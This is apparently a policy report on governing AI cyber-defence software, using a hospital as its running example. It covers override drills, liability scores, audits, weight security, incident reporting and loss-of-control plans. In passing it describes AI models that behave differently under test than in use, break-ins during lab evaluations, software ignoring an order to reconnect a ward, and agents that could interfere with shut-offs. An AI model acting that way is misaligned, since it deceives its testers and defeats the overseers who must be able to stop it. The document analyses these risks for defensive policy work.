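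Human approval protects patients only if somebody can respond in time. Kang and colleagues therefore treat oversight as a quantity that an organisation can measure:

**chance of intervention = probability that a qualified person can override the software within the time allowed**

Suppose the hospital holds 20 night drills, and the engineer overrides the software within the allowed ten minutes in 13 of them. The estimated chance of an override in time is then 65 percent. Passing the audit in *SecODD* would require 95 percent, or 19 of the 20 drills.

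Actions in the top tier that affect passwords, customers or shared policies need approval from two people. This guards against an error by one tired or deceived person, but it takes longer. If each of two managers independently answers within ten minutes 80 percent of the time, both do so 64 percent of the time. Against an intruder who encrypts records in under ten minutes, requiring the second approval could do more harm than good. Against slow attackers the delay does little harm, and the second approval is useful even if nobody fakes an alarm, because people also make ordinary mistakes.

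### Liability for mistakes

It can be hard to tell who is to blame when the software makes a mistake. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said this uncertainty gives companies less reason to invest in security. Several argued that liability has improved security where it exists, for example through consumer protection, purchasing rules or insurance.

Kang and colleagues propose a score for how much of the responsibility falls on the organisation that uses the defender:

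**score = α × (action outside the limits) + β × (1 − chance of intervention) + γ × (required safeguard failed)**

The first and last brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose policymakers set α at 5, β at 3 and γ at 2. If the hospital's software wrongly disconnects a monitor, an action outside its limits, with a 65 percent chance of intervention and all safeguards in place, the score is 5 + 3 × 0.35 = 6.05. If it wrongly disconnects an office laptop, an action within its limits, under the same conditions, the score is 1.05.

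Investigators would use the score to organise their investigation, not to calculate damages. The score depends heavily on its weights, which Kang and colleagues leave to policymakers. Investigators would also look at who could have prevented the mistake. The hospital would be responsible for badly written limits, and the software's maker for an unsafe update.

The last term covers seven safeguards: declared limits, human review, independent testing, protected logs, prompt security updates, rehearsed overrides, and incident reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days. Kang and colleagues call these together a "safe harbor", though they give no automatic legal immunity. Only the top tier requires all seven, so a small clinic that automates only reversible actions would not need them all. But a clinic without a night shift may have the strongest reason to automate more, and it could struggle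 to pay for independent testing.

Clear records would help settle disputes over ordinary faults even if no serious attack occurred. However, liability could do harm if courts punished wrong disconnections but not missed attacks. Managers would then have a reason to keep requiring human approval even when attackers were fast and the software was reliable.

### What the SecODD audit tests

Kang and colleagues apply their rules to two invented failures. In the first, staff are carrying out an approved migration that changes file names in bulk on an important server. The software treats this as ransomware and isolates the server, so customers lose a service. The software passes the tests of records, human control and recovery, but fails the test of its limits because they did not include the migration.

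In the second case, computer clocks drift during maintenance, so valid one-time login codes stop working. The software mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks people out of their accounts across the organisation. It falls short on both limits to its actions and human control, because it involves a person only after it has acted.

The researchers draw sensible remedies from these cases. Software should require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates a server. When it lacks information about planned changes, it should advise rather than act. It should also no longer have the authority to cancel every password by itself.

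The audit shows that investigators could use the rules to trace a failure to its causes and to the people who could have prevented it. It does not show that the rules prevent failures, because the researchers did not run a defender on a live network. They also wrote the rules and the cases themselves, so the passes and failures follow from details they chose.

A more serious gap is that both cases are false alarms. Suppose real ransomware reaches one of the hospital's clinical servers during maintenance, when the software may only give advice. The engineer needs 30 minutes to respond, but the ransomware finishes in ten. The software stays within its limits, the logs are complete, the override works and staff later restore the server from a backup. The software could pass all four tests even though the wards lost their records for a night. The hospital should add a case like this to its audit,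 so that the audit also counts the harm from giving the software too little authority.

### Protecting weights and testing models

The theft in *AI 2027* is the clearest reason to protect model weights. Developers aiming for RAND's two highest security levels would store weights on isolated machines, protect the weights while the model runs and watch for suspicious behaviour by staff. They could also limit how much data leaves the building each day. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 5 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy it, and a newer model may have replaced it by then. These limits would not protect research secrets, which can fit in a short document.

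Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that many leading developers still had security closer to that of a university or a start-up. They acknowledged that better protection would be expensive and would change how companies vet staff, buy equipment and design buildings. If a law required the highest level of security from every developer, perhaps only a few companies could comply, and those companies would gain more control over the technology.

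The benefit of protecting weights also depends on how good open models are. Rescorla argues that safeguards on closed models cannot stop sophisticated users, who can switch to open ones. If open models catch up within 4 to 7 months, protecting weights mainly gives defenders that much extra time. If nobody tries to steal a model, the same controls would still make tampering harder, but that alone might not justify the highest security level.

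Testing before release is a response to scenarios such as "Take-Off", in which a dangerous model appears safe. The roundtable's organisers suggest structured tests, independent audits and standard disclosures to government. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Tests can also cause harm, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluations showed, so they need verified isolation. Testing would be useful even if no model ever deceived its testers, because buyers such as the hospital would learn more about what they were buying.

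An American executive order of June 2026 provides for classified tests of AI models, according to the machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the administration to publish its framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The coalition argues that Congress needs the framework to write laws and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. This is a strong argument for publishing the criteria and naming who makes the decisions, but a weaker one for publishing the test questions, since developers could train models to pass them.

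### Early access for defenders

In the scenario about highly autonomous agents, strong AI tools reach attackers before hospitals have prepared. Developers could give defenders access first. Under one proposal, they would promote low-risk abilities widely, offer riskier ones to vetted users such as security researchers, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. Some of them could then test the networks of hospitals and power companies.

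Early access could be cheap for a hospital that already has security engineers. In a 2024 test by the security company XBOW, its AI system matched an expert with more than 20 years of experience on about 100 challenges, and took 28 minutes where the expert took 40 hours. But XBOW was testing its own product, and such challenges are simpler than a hospital network.

Finding flaws early helps a hospital only if it can also fix them. A four-month head start is far shorter than health care's average patching time of 491 days. According to a 2024 industry report, organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Governments could therefore help hospitals more by also paying for software that tests patches and lists every machine on the network.

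Early access lets developers decide who counts as a defender. A large bank would probably qualify sooner than a volunteer who maintains free software, although millions of people may depend on the volunteer's work. Developers could publish their criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. The tools could also leak. Criminals already use pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences, and a leaked AI tool could speed up attackers who would otherwise have remained slow.

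### Reporting incidents

The 84-day delay in the Medicare case shows why governments might make reporting compulsory. A useful rule would specify which incidents companies must report, when and to whom. A clearinghouse could then compare reports from different companies and notice when several small intrusions belong to one campaign. AGORA lists an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse among the provisions of the June executive order.

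Companies may object that early reports are often wrong, reveal trade secrets or expose victims to further attacks. Splitting the report into an early warning and a later explanation can reduce these problems. The hospital could be warned within 24 hours that an agent has its passwords, while the developer takes 30 days to explain the cause. Small developers would find any deadline harder to meet, so a short standard form would help them most.

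Incident reporting is useful in almost every future because it produces the data that scenario planners lack. If few incidents occur, a complete record would support lower estimates of the danger, and governments could relax other rules.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In July 2025, they found that no clear thresholds existed for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials in the European exercises had a similar problem with AI-driven cyberattacks.

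Their proposals cover three stages. For detection, governments and developers would agree on a definition and warning signs, improve their tests and share information, including on who uses large amounts of computing power. For escalation, developers would write and rehearse procedures, while governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, developers would prepare fast, flexible measures and support further research, because existing measures may fail once an AI system controls significant resources.

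Stix and colleagues classify incidents by how severe they are and how hard they are to contain, which could help to set thresholds. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and includes human extinction. If the hospital's software ignored an order to reconnect a ward for an hour, that would probably be a deviation. A response plan can help with the first two categories but not with strict loss of control, which has to be prevented.

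The response could also escalate in steps. A cloud company might first suspend an agent's account, then slow its processors, and cut the power only if it had evidence of major danger. A mistaken shutdown could disrupt hospitals that use the same data centre. Someone could also abuse the authority to order a shutdown, for instance against a government's critics or a company's rivals. A law should therefore name who may give the order and require an independent review afterwards.

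Most of the plan would be useful even if no loss of control occurred, because the same contacts and procedures would help against human intruders or a faulty update. Research on containing highly capable AI would have fewer other uses.

### Seven recommendations about autonomous agents

The scenario about highly autonomous cyber-capable agents comes with seven recommendations. Each could work without the others, but the suggested order starts with understanding the threat, because governments could otherwise spend money on the wrong defences.

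| Recommendation | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Track the agents' progress and spread | Measure the cost of each successful attack as well as the success rate | Tests can quickly become too easy |
| Share information about incidents | Common deadlines and a clearinghouse | Reports can expose victims or secrets |
| Fund research on defence | Decoy computers that reveal AI attackers | Many of the ideas are unproven |
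| Strengthen essential services | Subsidies and technical help for hospitals | A shared autonomous defender could fail everywhere at once |
| Control access to models, computing power and money | Identity checks on whoever operates an agent | Open models and hijacked computers avoid the checks |
| Fund research on the safe use of offensive agents | A second AI that monitors the first | The research could make such agents more attractive |
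| Set legal limits on offensive agents | Approval by a minister or president | Other states cannot easily verify compliance |

Strengthening essential services is the safest of these for the hospital, since better backups and faster patching help against human attackers too. The value of access controls depends more on the scenario, because they could slow a criminal who rents computing power but would do little against a state that owns data centres. Identity checks also cost a small cloud company more per customer than a large one.

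The recommendations on offensive agents are based on the judgement that a complete ban would probably fail because states have strong reasons to build such agents. That may be right, but it does not make the agents safe to use. For example, operators need an emergency shut-off that nobody else, including the agent, can interfere with. Nobody has shown that this is possible with an agent designed to overcome security measures.

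### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of the binding rules apply to developers of the most powerful models and not to a hospital that buys a defender.

| Measure | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with some duties postponed | Cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models, and cybersecurity for high-risk systems |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Assessing and reducing the risk of loss of control |
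| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | Identifying, responding to and reporting critical safety incidents |
| New York and Illinois laws | Passed; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety rules for developers of the most advanced models |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Promise | Internal controls and outside auditors |
| United Nations norms | Promise | Not attacking other countries' critical infrastructure |

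EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. Stix and colleagues note that both the EU code and the California law cover loss of control, so some of RAND's proposals are becoming duties. The White House accord also covers outside audits, but violating it would not be illegal.

None of this establishes what the hospital's software may do at two in the morning. Kang and colleagues reviewed existing rules on AI and cybersecurity, including the EU AI Act, and found none that specifies whether a particular defensive action is within authorised limits or whether a person could have stopped it in time.

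The United States may replace some state laws with a federal one. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. Companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. The bill would give the federal government control over the subjects covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws.

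It grew out of a broader draft in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft applied its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have faced an audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The revenue threshold spares small firms these duties, but a small developer could still release a dangerous open model. The draft counted a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion, and an attack that closed a twelve-bed ward would fall far below that.

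Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports a backlash against the draft from labour unions and consumer advocates, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is unclear what Congress will do about AI and that states may move faster.

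The norms agreed at the United Nations are not legally binding, but states have some legal duties to each other. They must take reasonable steps to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries, and in an armed conflict they must not attack civilian targets. These duties are hard to enforce when an agent operates across several countries, and they bind governments more directly than companies.

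### Why a scenario cannot show that a rule is worth its cost

Suppose keeping an engineer on site every night costs the hospital $300,000 a year. In the scenario where slow attackers fool the software, the engineer would prevent a loss of $3 million. If that is the only benefit, the expense is worthwhile when the annual probability of the scenario is above this threshold:

**break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ loss it would prevent = $300,000 ÷ $3,000,000 = 10 percent**

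The scenario shows how the loss could happen and why an engineer might prevent it, but not whether the probability is 1 percent or 20 percent. The $3 million is also partly invented, because the writer decides how bad the attack is and how well the engineer performs.

A plausible scenario can be enough to justify cheap, reversible preparation. For example, a drill for switching off the software might cost $3,000. If it prevented a $3 million loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss was above 0.1 percent. Few managers would need a careful forecast to approve the drill, and they could cancel it the next year if it proved useless.

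A legal rule needs more evidence because it applies to everyone. Requiring 1,000 hospitals to keep an engineer on site would cost $300 million a year, some of it spent at hospitals that face little risk or have better alternatives. The government would need data on attacks, a trial in some hospitals, or at least estimates from people who disagree. It could also give the rule an expiry date, as in the American draft, where the audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

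### The measures in the hospital's four futures

The ratings below are judgements about how each measure would affect security and patient care. They do not consider price, and they follow the same reasoning as the hospital's loss table.

| Measure | Slow attackers, sound defender | Fast attackers, sound defender | Slow attackers, manipulable defender | Fast attackers, manipulable defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
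| Limits on permitted actions | Little effect | Could harm | Helps | Helps |
| Rehearsed recovery and off switch | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Protected logs | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Human approval of every disconnection | Little effect | Could harm | Helps | Could harm |
| Liability for wrong disconnections only | Little effect | Could harm | Helps | Could harm |
| Protection of model weights | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Helps |
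| Testing before release | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Early access for defenders | Could harm if it leaks | Helps | Could harm if it leaks | Helps |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Emergency plan for loss of control | Little effect | Helps | Helps | Helps |

Rehearsed recovery, protected logs, testing and incident reporting help in all four futures, if the tests are properly isolated. The hospital can start rehearsing recovery and protecting its logs immediately, and ask its supplier for evidence of testing. Limits on what the software may do could cause harm in only one future, where attackers are fast and the software is sound. The hospital should keep these limits until attacks have become too fast for its engineer and the software has passed both outside tests.
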